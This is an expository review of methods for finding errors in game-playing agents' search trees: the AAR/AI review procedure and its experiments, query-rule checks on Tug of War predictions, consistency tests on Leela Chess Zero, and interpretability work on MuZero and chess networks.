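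Limited depth causes a different kind of error. Imagine a chess program that searches six moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Sacrificing a rook first would delay the loss until the eighth move, beyond the reach of the search, so the program gives up the rook and later loses the queen as well. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. A perfect value function would have accounted for the loss of the queen, so in this sense the error again lies in the learned component, but a deeper search would also have fixed it. Every position and move in the tree is legal, so the reviewer has no impossible state to point to.

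Searching further usually helps, but not always. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied the most popular form of the planning method behind AlphaZero, which averages the results of many simulations instead of applying minimax directly. They built artificial games in which every position is either won or lost. In the harshest version, every wrong move by the winning side turns a won position into a lost one. They proved that more search can then lead to worse decisions, even when the program evaluates every position perfectly. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish the two moves.

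The proof applies only when the number that controls how widely the program explores is extremely high. For a search of 100 positions, it must be at least about 330, whereas the standard formula uses about 1.4. Nguyen and Ramanujan also saw the effect in experiments with a range of their artificial games, but earlier researchers who looked for the equivalent problem in minimax found that it was not widespread in real games. The effect is a clear case of a planner failing with perfect inputs, but it is probably rare. Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem does not cover the Tug of War agent, which uses minimax.

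Chance events are a more practical concern. Damage in Tug of War varies randomly, but the transition model predicts only one next state. Suppose a purchase leads to an even fight. If the agent wins the fight, its chance of winning the game is 0.9, and if it loses, 0.2, so the purchase is worth the average, 0.55. If the model predicts a win, the planner will value the purchase at 0.9 and prefer it to a safe alternative worth 0.6. More training can't solve this, because no single prediction is correct. Planners for dice games such as backgammon avoid the problem by including every outcome and weighting it by its probability.

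Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, a 2022 conference paper, says that predicting only one future limits an agent's performance in games of chance, and introduces a version of MuZero that can represent several. He (2022) reports that this version significantly outperformed the original in such games. But *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the original MuZero did surprisingly well despite predicting only one future, partly because its learned policy steered the search away from some misleading branches.

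Lam and colleagues say that one prediction is adequate for their game because random variations largely cancel out when many units fight. This is plausible for big battles but less convincing when a base is about to fall or two small forces are evenly matched, and those moments often decide games.

The agent also can't see how much unspent money the enemy has, although it can see its own. A player could work out the enemy's savings from earlier purchases, but the agent sees only the current state, so it can't be sure what the enemy can afford. Even the best possible prediction from this information will sometimes be wrong.

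The clearest counterexample comes from simultaneous choices. Suppose that A is worth 0.70 if the enemy buys X and 0.60 if the enemy buys Y, while B is worth 0.55 against X and 0.80 against Y. All four values are exactly right. Minimax picks A, which guarantees 0.60. But both players buy at the same time, so the agent could choose at random, taking A five times out of seven and B twice. Its average chance of winning is then

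- against X: (5 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.55) / 7 ≈ 0.657
- against Y: (5 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.80) / 7 ≈ 0.657

The random choice guarantees more than A does, whatever the enemy buys. An agent that always follows minimax loses almost six percentage points here, even with perfect predictions.

This is a known weakness of treating simultaneous games as if players took turns. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, point out that an agent in such a game generally has to randomise to leave opponents nothing to exploit. Their planner repeatedly plays out each decision against itself and shifts towards actions that would have done better so far. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), the tree search is the only part of AlphaZero that has to change for such games, so the mistake is in the search.

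It is unknown how often this makes the Tug of War agent play worse. In many positions, one purchase is best whatever the enemy does, so randomising gains nothing.

The argument by Lam and colleagues is still a good guide to where to look first, since the learned components make thousands of predictions per decision and some are plainly wrong. Someone also has to check the planner, but this is a much smaller job because its rules are short, written by people and the same at every decision. A reviewer who understands game theory can examine them once, without being good at Tug of War.

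### Impossible predictions and wrong ones

The rules of a game exclude many predictions, but most wrong predictions are legal. Suppose the transition model predicts that four enemy marines will survive a fight that would actually leave twelve. This prediction breaks no rules, since the enemy owns buildings that produce marines, no base has regained health, and nothing has changed in a lane that should have stayed the same. A reviewer can spot the error only by knowing how such fights usually go, and a reviewer who plays worse than the agent may predict them less accurately than the transition model does.

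Lam and colleagues (2022) separate these two kinds of knowledge. A "sound" rule follows from the game itself, so a prediction that breaks it must be a fault. A "suspicion" rule describes what usually happens, so a prediction that breaks it only deserves investigation. The healing base breaks a sound rule, while the two similar lines with opposite forecasts break a suspicion rule. Suspicion rules are less reliable when checking a superhuman agent, because the agent may be right about an unusual case that the reviewer has never seen.

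Software could catch some of the errors that common sense misses. The replay shows what happened after the purchases both players made, but that is at most one of the 200 pairings the agent considered for the first half-minute. For the others, a developer could set up the position in the game engine, run the fight several times and compare the results with the prediction. This would test the transition model without relying on anyone's skill. It would not show whether a state is worth 0.6 or 0.7, because that depends on how both sides play for the rest of the game.

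A person could recognise all five faults in the case study from the rules or common sense. The reviewers had no other way to recognise a fault, so the case study can't show how common such faults are among the agent's errors. If a tree held 1,000 wrong predictions and only 50 were impossible, a reviewer who found only those 50 would have a recall of 5%.

Repairing impossible predictions can also hide an error. Suppose a base has 400 health, the transition model predicts 600, and the correct figure is 300. A developer could add code that caps predicted health at its current value, which would change the prediction to 400. The prediction would still be wrong by 100, but reviewers would no longer have a reason to question it.

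## Following a structured review

The five developers in the 2021 case study had no set procedure. Without one, reviewers who know the system less well would have to invent their own while still learning to read the tree. In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) proposed a fixed procedure called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). They worried that two people might assess the same agent differently only because they used different methods.

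The procedure comes from the after-action review, a method the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for debriefing soldiers after training exercises. A leader asks the soldiers what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how they could do better, and the group agrees on an account. Hospitals, transport services and fire crews have since adopted the method. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit.

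That benefit may not carry over to reviewing an agent. Soldiers review their own conduct, can explain what they were thinking, and then try to improve. A reviewer using AAR/AI usually works alone, judges decisions that someone else's program made, and can't ask the agent about anything its tree doesn't show.

### The seven steps

A facilitator runs the session and the reviewer answers the questions. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review.

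1. Define the rules. The facilitator explains the game, the display and how the review will work.
2. Explain the agent's objective. The facilitator explains how the agent can win.
3. Review what was supposed to happen. Before watching the next round, the reviewer says what the agent should do.
4. Identify what happened. The reviewer watches the round and describes it.
5. Examine why it happened. The reviewer suggests a reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then uses the agent's search tree to explain the decision.
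6. Formalise what the decision taught. The reviewer says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
7. Formalise what the whole session taught. The reviewer looks back over all the decisions and considers what went well and what didn't.

The reviewer therefore commits to an expectation before seeing the move, and to a reason before seeing the search tree. Dodge and colleagues think this helps because people have to construct their own explanation, and education research has found that students who explain material to themselves learn more than those who rely on worked examples.

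Step 3 needs some care when the agent is the better player, because the reviewer's opinion of what should happen is a poor standard. In a 2022 experiment, Khanna and colleagues instead asked people to predict what the agent would do. A wrong prediction shows the reviewer where their understanding of the agent is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the agent erred.

### One decision, step by step

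Decision point 8 in that experiment had two faults in a single predicted state. A reviewer might find them as follows.

The replay pauses before the agent buys anything. The reviewer predicts which lane the agent will build in and which units it will choose, then watches the round and writes down what the agent bought. When asked why the agent made those choices, the reviewer guesses that it is strengthening an attack in the top lane.

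The reviewer then opens the tree and starts with the agent's top-ranked action. Two of the lines that follow it are nearly identical, except that the agent later buys one marine building in the first and two in the second. In the first line, the agent puts its chance of winning above 99%, mostly by destroying the enemy's top base. In the second, it puts the chance at 0.1% because it predicts that it will lose its own bottom base. The same state shows 21 of the agent's marines in the top lane, which makes the predicted defeat even stranger. The agent has four marine buildings in that lane and, by the researchers' estimate, could have at most four marines there.

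The reviewer marks the state and describes both problems. They might propose changing the forecast to resemble those of the neighbouring lines, and the army to match the buildings. They then check the remaining states in that row before starting on another. At step 6, they might decline to let the agent choose between close alternatives in positions like this one. At step 7, they would ask whether the same reversal had appeared in other decisions.

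### What people did with the questions

Mai and colleagues first tried AAR/AI with 11 students who had never taken a class in AI. Each student worked with a facilitator and thought aloud over paper trees that showed the agent's four best actions. They reviewed every third decision of a 22-decision game, plus the last one, and had about 50 minutes in all.

Many of them said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. Some found the questions repetitive, and one saw no benefit because they believed their experience of strategy games already let them understand the agent.

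The researchers also classified the students' remarks with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to sort learning into six levels, from recalling facts to creating new ideas. All 11 students reached the fifth level, evaluation, at least once, and ten reached the sixth. But the scale measures the kind of remark, so a wrong remark can still rank high. One student's suggestion that the agent should save a few minerals every round counted as level six, whether or not it was good advice. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis reveals little about accuracy.

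The wording of each question strongly influenced the answers. When asked what should happen next, students mostly described what could happen (71 of 122 classified remarks), and when asked about improving the agent, they often described how to do something (56 of 114). Only 10 of all 750 remarks were judgements of the agent, but this count excludes answers to the question that most directly called for one, which was whether the student would let the agent decide.

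Asking people for a reason can also lead them to invent one. Several students became sure that the agent was following a long-term strategy, and one described "a whole game plan from the beginning". But the agent searches only two rounds ahead, and nothing in the tree could have shown such a plan. This is a danger in reviewing a strong agent, because a reviewer who believes it has a long-term strategy can excuse almost any bad move as part of that strategy.

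The second study compared the full tree with the search stump. The two groups' bug reports differed in content as well as in number. In all four reports from the stump group, participants disagreed with the agent's strategy, and in three of those they complained that it had left money unspent at decision point 36. The agent won the game at decision point 37, so the unspent money can hardly have mattered. Participants with the full tree made some similar complaints, but they could also compare individual predictions with what happened. One noticed that the agent had predicted marines where only two immortals appeared.

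Students had two minutes to study each explanation. Of the 21 with usable screen recordings, ten only panned and zoomed the display, so they saw only the branches that the designers had chosen to show first. Among the fifteen students who rated their workload, those with the tree reported less mental demand than those with the stump (a median of 11 against 14.5) but more frustration (9 against 3). Fifteen responses are too few to draw firm conclusions from either difference.

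Everyone in both studies used AAR/AI, so neither study could show whether it helped.

### A comparison with and without AAR/AI

Khanna and colleagues made that comparison in 2022. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no classes in AI, and assigned them by coin flip, 33 to AAR/AI and 32 to a group without it. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, everyone watched the same game and searched the same trees for problems at decision points 8 and 15, spending 10 to 40 minutes on each.

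Each of the two trees contained five known faults, but the researchers avoided telling people what counted as a fault. They instructed people, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

| Average per person | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without AAR/AI (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The differences in reports and recall would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001 for each). The difference in precision was barely significant (p = 0.046), and it was not significant when the researchers analyzed errors in predicted states and errors in estimated outcomes separately. Each of the ten faults was found by more people in the AAR/AI group than in the other group.

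Both groups did badly in absolute terms. People with AAR/AI earned credit worth an average of 2.3 faults out of ten, and people without it averaged 0.8.

The averages suggest that AAR/AI did not simply make people report everything they saw. People with AAR/AI submitted 6.9 more reports each than the other group and earned credit for 1.53 more faults, or 0.22 faults per extra report. The other group earned credit for about 0.13 faults per report. If the extra reports had been indiscriminate, they should have yielded fewer faults per report than the reports people made without AAR/AI.

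### How the scoring works

Each fault was worth two points, one for marking its location in the tree and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. A person who reported the same fault several times got credit for it only once. The two measures are then

recall = points earned / (2 × number of faults)

precision = points earned / (2 × number of reports)

Khanna and colleagues illustrate this with an invented participant, Cindy, who submits four reports on a tree with three faults. She earns one point for marking the location of fault A without describing it, and two for marking and describing fault B. She misses fault C. She has three of six possible points, so her recall is 50%. Her precision is 3/(2 × 4), or about 38%.

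Cindy scores 38% because all four of her reports point to fault B and she gets credit for it only once. Under the ordinary definition of precision she would score 100%, since all four mark the location of a real fault.

The average precision of 0.179 therefore doesn't mean that 82% of the reports were false alarms. Some were repeats, and others found a fault but described it poorly. The researchers scored both groups in the same way, so the figures can be used to compare the groups, but a developer can't use them to predict how many reports would be wrong.

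Khanna and colleagues also state that people with AAR/AI were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. They base this on an odds ratio of 5.9, which is not a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault, the first group is four times as likely to find it, but its odds of finding it are six times as high (40/60 divided by 10/90). Mean recall was 2.9 times as high with AAR/AI, so "about three times" is a better summary of how much more people found.

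### What caused the difference

The group without AAR/AI also did most of the first four steps. Its members had the same tutorial on the rules and the agent's objective, predicted the agent's next purchase, watched it and described what the agent had done. Because both groups predicted the agent's move, the experiment can't show whether doing so helps, although Dodge and colleagues had singled out prediction as a powerful part of the process.

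Unlike the other group, the AAR/AI group could label each problem they reported, and they explained why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, both after the replay and for each problem. They had to finish each row of the tree they started before moving to another, while the other group could move between rows freely. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions.

Any of these could have produced much of the improvement. The rule about rows is a strong candidate, because people who must declare a row finished before leaving it are less likely to skip part of it. Time spent on the task is another. Khanna and colleagues don't report how many faults each group found per minute, so the unaided group might have caught up considerably if the software had kept them at the task for longer. A defender of AAR/AI could fairly reply that getting people to look for longer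 is part of what a good procedure should do, but a minimum time limit might do that more simply.

The scoring may also have favoured the AAR/AI group. Half of the points were for describing the fault, and people in this group answered three questions about each problem, while the others wrote one description. One participant noted that three extra marines had appeared although nothing had changed, said they did not know why, and then proposed changing the state to three enemy marines "to match the previous prediction". The last answer makes it much clearer that the participant understood the fault. An unaided participant who understood it equally well had no prompt to add such an answer. The scorers could probably also tell from the format of the answers which group a person was in.

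Researchers could separate these causes by testing each feature with and without the others. Testing three features (the questions, the row rule and the labels) would require eight groups, or about 256 people at 32 per group. Researchers would also need to hold time constant.

Someone reviewing Tug of War trees can use all of AAR/AI, so it hardly matters to them which part of it helps. It matters more in other games, because a reviewer can finish every row of a small, tidy display but not of a tree with thousands of states. If most of the benefit came from the row rule, AAR/AI may help much less with trees that large. If most of it came from the questions, they should transfer fairly easily.

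### Easier than a real review, and harder

All the faults came from errors that the agent had made naturally, but pilot participants rarely noticed the subtle ones. The researchers therefore exaggerated nine of the ten. For example, they set the health of a badly damaged base to exactly zero, so that the agent predicted a win after it had already lost. Khanna and colleagues found no sign that the size of the exaggeration affected people's success.

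They left only one fault at its natural size, a prediction with one marine fewer than its neighbours in a lane where all the purchases were the same. Nobody in the unaided group found it. This is a reason to suspect that recall would be lower for the errors an agent makes on its own, but a single fault can't show that, and finding this one also required people to compare several states.

The researchers also chose two decisions for their faults, and displayed 5 of the agent's 20 actions (the top two, the middle one and the bottom two) with everything a person needed to recognise each fault. They told participants at the start that the agent would lose. Real reviewers don't have this help, and the tree they are looking at may have no faults. Because every tree in the experiment contained five faults, the experiment didn't measure how often people would report faults in a tree that had none.

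Other conditions made the task harder than necessary. Sessions lasted two hours, including the tutorial, and Khanna and colleagues think this was too short for people to find everything. Participants were new to the game and the display, and the researchers wouldn't tell them whether a suspected problem was real. A trained reviewer with a list of the game's rules and a whole day could well do much better than 23%.

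These conditions applied to both groups, so they don't undermine the finding that the AAR/AI group did better. But they make the recall figures a poor predictor of what reviewers would achieve elsewhere.

The people who designed AAR/AI also ran the experiment, prepared the faults and scored the answers, so a replication by an independent group would be very useful. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) includes a later study from the same university on a different question. Ten people used an adapted version of AAR/AI to rank agents that played a four-in-a-row board game. The researchers had damaged the agents' neural networks by varying amounts. The participants ranked the agents well overall but had trouble with those of similar strength. Nobody did the task without AAR/AI, so the study doesn't test its effect.

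### Labels and workload

Khanna and colleagues added labels to AAR/AI, hoping people would start to notice patterns across faults. Participants could write anything as a label, and some wrote "bored" or "abc". Others described a problem with the agent ("bad prediction"), something in the game ("nexus health", where a nexus is a base) or an arithmetic error ("battlefield counting issues").

These more meaningful labels correlated with higher scores (0.54 for labels about AI, 0.50 for counting and 0.46 for the game), while the other kinds had small negative correlations. In the labeled reports, one person found faults by working through the second level of the tree state by state and looking deeper whenever something seemed off. Another counted nine marines where the display showed six. A third saw that a base's health was low in one state and full in the next.

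The correlations are weak evidence that labelling helps. People who understand the game and the tree are likely to write better labels and find more faults, whether or not labelling helps them. The researchers also appear to have correlated the points people earned under each kind of label with their total points. The first figure is part of the second, so some positive correlation is almost automatic. Everyone who could use labels also had the rest of AAR/AI, so there is no group to compare them with.

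The researchers had expected AAR/AI to increase workload, because extra explanation had come with more mental demand in their earlier experiment. But the two groups' workload ratings didn't differ significantly on any of the five scales, including time pressure, even though the AAR/AI group had spent longer on the task.

This is far from proof that AAR/AI requires no extra effort. Fourteen of the 65 people didn't complete the questionnaire, and if they were the most tired, the averages are too low. A sample of 51 may also be too small for a real difference to reach significance. Khanna and colleagues leave the question open, and point out that extra effort might be welcome if it goes into scrutinising the agent.

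### How many reviewers it would take

If one reviewer misses most of the faults, several working separately might find nearly all of them. Suppose that each reviewer has the same chance p of finding any given fault, and that reviewers succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If we take mean recall as a rough estimate of the chance that one reviewer finds a given fault, nine reviewers with AAR/AI would find about 91% of the faults, since 1 − 0.767⁹ ≈ 0.91. Without AAR/AI, it would take 28 reviewers to find 90%, since 1 − 0.92²⁸ ≈ 0.90.

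These estimates are optimistic because some faults are harder to find than others. If a reviewer with AAR/AI had a 44.6% chance of finding each fault in the easier half and a 2% chance of finding each one in the harder half, mean recall would still be 23.3%. Nine reviewers would then find nearly all of the easy faults but only 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. The team would need 80 reviewers to find 90% overall.

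Reviewers who share a blind spot make this worse. If they all check predictions only against the rules of the game, they will all miss a prediction that is legal but wrong. If the display hides a branch, none of them can find errors in that branch. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot doesn't help.

Chance, rather than such a blind spot, could explain why all 32 unaided participants missed one natural-sized fault. If each person had an 8% chance of finding a fault, all 32 would miss it about 7% of the time. With ten faults, it would be unremarkable for this to happen to one of them.

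Combining reports from more reviewers also brings in more mistaken ones. At the rates in the experiment, nine people with AAR/AI would submit about 119 reports, and 28 people without it would submit about 176. Someone would have to merge the duplicates and decide which of the remaining reports described real errors. Deciding is quick when a reviewer reports a broken rule, but much slower when a reviewer disagrees with a forecast.

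Choosing better reviewers may work as well as adding more. Individual results varied widely, and one participant with AAR/AI earned 14 of the 20 points, a recall of 70%. Two independent reviewers who reliably achieved that recall would together find 91% of the faults, the same share as nine average reviewers. But a single high score could be partly luck, so a team would need to test its reviewers on several trees with known faults before relying on two of them.

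## Turning one discovered fault into an automatic check

A person has to find the first prediction that a base will regain health, after which a computer can find the rest. Lam and colleagues found this fault in their 2021 case study, then wrote a script that looked for it in every predicted state of every tree from six games the agent had lost. In four of the six, the agent predicted just before its defeat that base health would rise, sometimes by more than 10%.

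A person states what must hold, and a computer can then search thousands of states for exceptions. The developers did not run the script on games that the agent won, so it can't show that predicted healing contributed to the defeats.

### Writing a rule

In 2022, Lam and colleagues turned the script into a general tool called CheckList for RL (reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the agent). They adapted it from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. In the original method, a tester writes a sentence template and a program fills it in to make thousands of test sentences. If negating a positive sentence doesn't change the software's rating to negative, the tester has found an error.

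For the game-playing agent, the tool stores every search tree in a database, with tables for games, states, purchases and chances of winning. A query rule describes an error, and the database returns every record that matches the description. The tool supports three kinds of rule:

- A state rule examines one predicted state. For example, there are immortals in the top lane but no building there that could produce them.
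- A transition rule compares a state with the state predicted to follow it. For example, a base has more health afterwards than before.
- A symmetry rule compares two predictions that should mirror each other. For example, exchanging the top and bottom lanes should exchange the predicted results and change nothing else.

For the enemy's top base, the healing rule looks like this as a query:

`outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0`

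The input state is the earlier of the two. The 5.0 is a tolerance for small errors, since a network's estimate of health will often be off by a point or two. However, this tolerance would make the query ignore a violation that a screenshot in the paper shows as typical, in which a base's health rises from 1,991 to 1,994.

Symmetry rules require extra predictions, because the mirrored states are not in the tree. The tool makes an exchanged copy of each state and its purchases, then runs the agent's networks on the copy. If F exchanges the lanes and T is the transition model, the predictions should satisfy

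T(F(s), F(a), F(b)) = F(T(s, a, b))

for a state s and the two players' purchases a and b.

The tool can also exchange the players, but this symmetry is less exact. The agent can't see the enemy's unspent money, so in the exchanged copy it doesn't know how much unspent money it has itself, which it normally would. The missing number hardly affects where the troops will be half a minute later, but it could legitimately change the estimated chance of winning.

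A rule based on a sound idea can still make a poor query if it tests for exact values. One of the paper's examples looks for states in which the agent's top base has exactly 0 health and the agent's chance of winning is not exactly 0. Unless the software rounds the network's outputs first, this query would miss a base with a predicted health of 3 and flag a state in which the base is destroyed and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. In the 2021 tree that showed this kind of fault, the destroyed base's health was only approximately zero.

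### What the rules found in one lost game

The developers tried the tool on a single lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions.

| Error described by the rule | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 | Every decision point except the first two |
| Enemy's base loses health although the agent has no buildings to attack it | 6,311 | First five decision points |
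| Agent's top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decision points |
| Immortals without a building to produce them | 663 | Three decision points |
| Banelings without a building to produce them | 2 | Decision point 2 |

The enemy's top base therefore healed in about a quarter of all the predicted transitions. The total of 103,520 transitions is incompatible with the paper's stated maximum of 1,227 per tree, and the maximum is probably wrong. The paper also gives 3,680 as the number of states in a tree, and 28 trees of that size plus one of 480 would hold exactly 103,520.

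Counts like these can test a guess about what causes a fault. The developers noticed that bases healed most often in states where the agent's own base was weak, and proposed more training in such situations. But the enemy's top base healed 11 times as often as the agent's. An agent that usually wins should have encountered plenty of damaged enemy bases in training, so too little training on weak bases is at best part of the explanation.

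The counts don't show how large the errors were. A rise of 6 points and a rise of 600 each count once, and the developers report no breakdown by size. Running the same query with tolerances of 5, 50 and 200 would separate harmless imprecision from serious error.

The count of 26,540 matches overstates the number of separate faults. The agent makes 200 predictions from the current state alone, so one thing the transition model failed to learn can produce hundreds of matches at a single decision point. The count is also a poor guide to which fault to repair first, because one match in a branch that decides the move can matter more than a thousand elsewhere.

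### Rules written by newcomers

The developers knew the agent's weaknesses before they wrote their rules. To test people without that knowledge, Lam and colleagues recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. Each student attended a two-hour session, which included a 30-minute tutorial, and received a handout of example rules.

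The students wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 were sound, 16 were wrong and 12 were suspicion rules, whose matches may not be faults. One student wrote a suspicion rule that if the agent has banelings and the enemy has bought no immortal buildings, the enemy's base should lose health. This is often true, but the enemy may already own immortal buildings from an earlier wave.

Of the 110 usable rules, 61 concerned cause and effect, such as troops with no building to produce them. The largest group of these, 26 rules, covered predictions that the wrong player would win or lose. Another 22 were about symmetry, 20 about values outside their possible range (such as a base with more than 2,000 health), and 7 about quantities that can change in only one direction.

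Most of the rules were the students' own ideas. The researchers traced 5 to the handout and 30 to screenshots of faulty trees, and classed 76 as original. These add up to 111, one more than the number of usable rules, but original rules make up a little over two thirds of either total. Some took a form the researchers had not thought of.

The total of 110 rules overstates how many different ideas the students had. One student wrote 41 of them, mostly by checking the limits of a few quantities one after another. After writing a rule that the enemy wins if the agent's top base is destroyed, this student wrote seven more with almost the same structure. Another student wrote only 13 rules but covered 10 of the researchers' 15 categories, compared with an average of 6.7. Lam and colleagues suggest that the software could generate the obvious variations, leaving people free to think of new kinds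 of rule.

Thirteen percent of the rules were wrong. A wrong rule can return thousands of false matches, whereas a reviewer who misreads one state files only one false report. Someone who knows the game therefore has to approve each rule before anyone acts on its results. This is manageable because there are only 126 rules to check, compared with 103,520 transitions.

### What the study did not measure

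Lam and colleagues classified the students' rules but did not count how many of them the agent broke. They also did not estimate what share of the agent's faults the rules covered, or check whether any violation changed a decision. The study shows that newcomers can write correct rules, but not that those rules would catch most of an agent's faults.

An agent can obey many sound rules and still be useless. For example, a transition model that always predicts no change would pass all three example rules, because in its predictions bases never heal, troops always have the right buildings, and swapping the lanes swaps the results exactly. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a newer tool for testing trained agents, likewise warns that satisfying relations between test cases is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

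Software engineers use mutation testing to measure coverage. As *AgentAssay* (2026) explains, they plant small errors in a program and count the share that the tests catch. A developer could do the same with stored search trees, by removing a marine in one state or adding health to a base in another. If the students' rules caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their score would be 40%. The score would mean little unless the planted errors resembled real ones. If the developer planted only impossible states, the score would be misleadingly high, because those are the errors the rules describe.

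### The same method on a superhuman chess program

The search trees of the strongest chess programs contain only legal positions, so state and transition rules would find no errors in them. Symmetry rules still can, because they test the estimates of who is winning. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source program, this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

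They looked for sets of positions whose true values must be related, even though nobody knows the values themselves. If the inputs satisfy a relation P, the correct outputs must satisfy a relation Q, so the program f should obey

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies it to agents' actions and illustrates it with factorials. A tester who doesn't know the value of 20! can still check that a program's answer for 21! is 21 times its answer for 20!.

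Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues measured how far its ratings differed between positions that should have the same value:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
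| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The first row looks worst partly because it records the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, and partly because Fluri and colleagues generated those positions artificially. The other rows use positions from real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance.

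This is the strongest evidence that people can catch errors in the judgement of an agent that plays far better than they do. These checks need no expert, since even a beginner can understand why rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning. Lan and colleagues, by contrast, needed a strong Go program to confirm that the stones they added to Go positions were meaningless. A violation proves that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, but not which one. Large violations are also very rare, so this method finds a few severe mistakes and can't detect errors that Leela makes consistently across both positions.

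When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of violations fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for failures by repeatedly modifying positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

The rules need care even in chess, because reflecting the board from left to right puts the kings on squares from which they can't castle. In 349 of 500 pairs, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a test of how language models evaluate chess positions, removed castling rights from the reflected position and treated the two positions as only approximately equal. Fluri and colleagues avoided the problem by rotating and reflecting only positions without castling rights.

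### Agents whose predictions people can't read

Checks like those on Leela need only an agent's inputs and outputs, so they would also work on MuZero, which searches over internal codes. State and transition rules would not work, because they refer to quantities such as base health, which MuZero's codes do not label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the codes are hard to translate because MuZero's training requires them to predict rewards, good moves and final results, but not to preserve the position itself. A code can therefore lead to good decisions even if it records the board poorly.

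In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns each code back into a picture of the game. The decoder had no significant effect on playing strength. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead and blurry after twenty. The decoded pictures were less accurate in Atari games. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before the agent had looked ahead.

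The decoded Gomoku tree contained states that a query rule would flag immediately. In one, a player had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The Tug of War agent similarly kept searching after losing a base, which distorted its ranking of moves. In Gomoku, White's late five in a row did not change the estimate that Black would win, and on average such estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. A rule that flags any play after the game has ended would therefore return many harmless states.

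A blurry or impossible board could also come from a decoder error, even when the code is good. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder alongside the agent, so their results don't show how well anyone could decode an agent that someone else had already trained.

### What recent work recovers from inside the networks

Other researchers have looked for readable plans inside networks that have no search tree. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They inspected 96 grids of internal activity and found that 59 recorded where the boxes or the player would move later, but they could not interpret 21 others.

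They tested this interpretation by interfering with the network. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 grids cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. When they edited the movement grids to make the network take a different step, it did so 88% of the time. They also found part of a transition model in the network's weights, including signals that stop a planned path at a wall. In principle, someone could write a query rule to catch plans that push a box through a wall. But Sokoban has simple rules and a single player, and labeling the grids took detailed manual work.

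Chess is a harder test because, although the positions in Leela's search tree are readable, the network that ranks moves and rates positions is opaque. One response is to design networks that are easier to inspect. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that represents each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can tie internal activity to particular squares. The design also raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points, a large gain on the chess rating scale, so making a network easier to inspect need not weaken its play.

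In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the calculations of a Leela network into small features and wrote a rule for what each one seemed to detect. They then measured how often the rule held when its feature was active (precision) and how often the feature was active when the rule held (recall). A feature for the player's own pawns scored 100% on both. A feature for checkmate threats by the enemy queen scored 67% precision and 10% recall. The rules are therefore reliable for piece locations but much less so for tactics, where a reviewer most needs help.

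The researchers' main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they switched off the feature that detected White's pawn on one square near its king, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. This traces the mistake to a specific cause inside the network, but only after the fact, since any basic chess program would have found the checkmate.

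Even a correct reading of a network's plan may not reveal what the network will play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move a Leela network favoured at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output, usually because a safer move replaced it. A small program trained to read the network's internal activity could identify the player's next move in the winning line in up to 79% of these puzzles. A reviewer who decoded that line would have wrongly concluded that the network was about to play it. A search tree is a more dependable guide to the move played, because a fixed calculation determines the move from the tree's contents.

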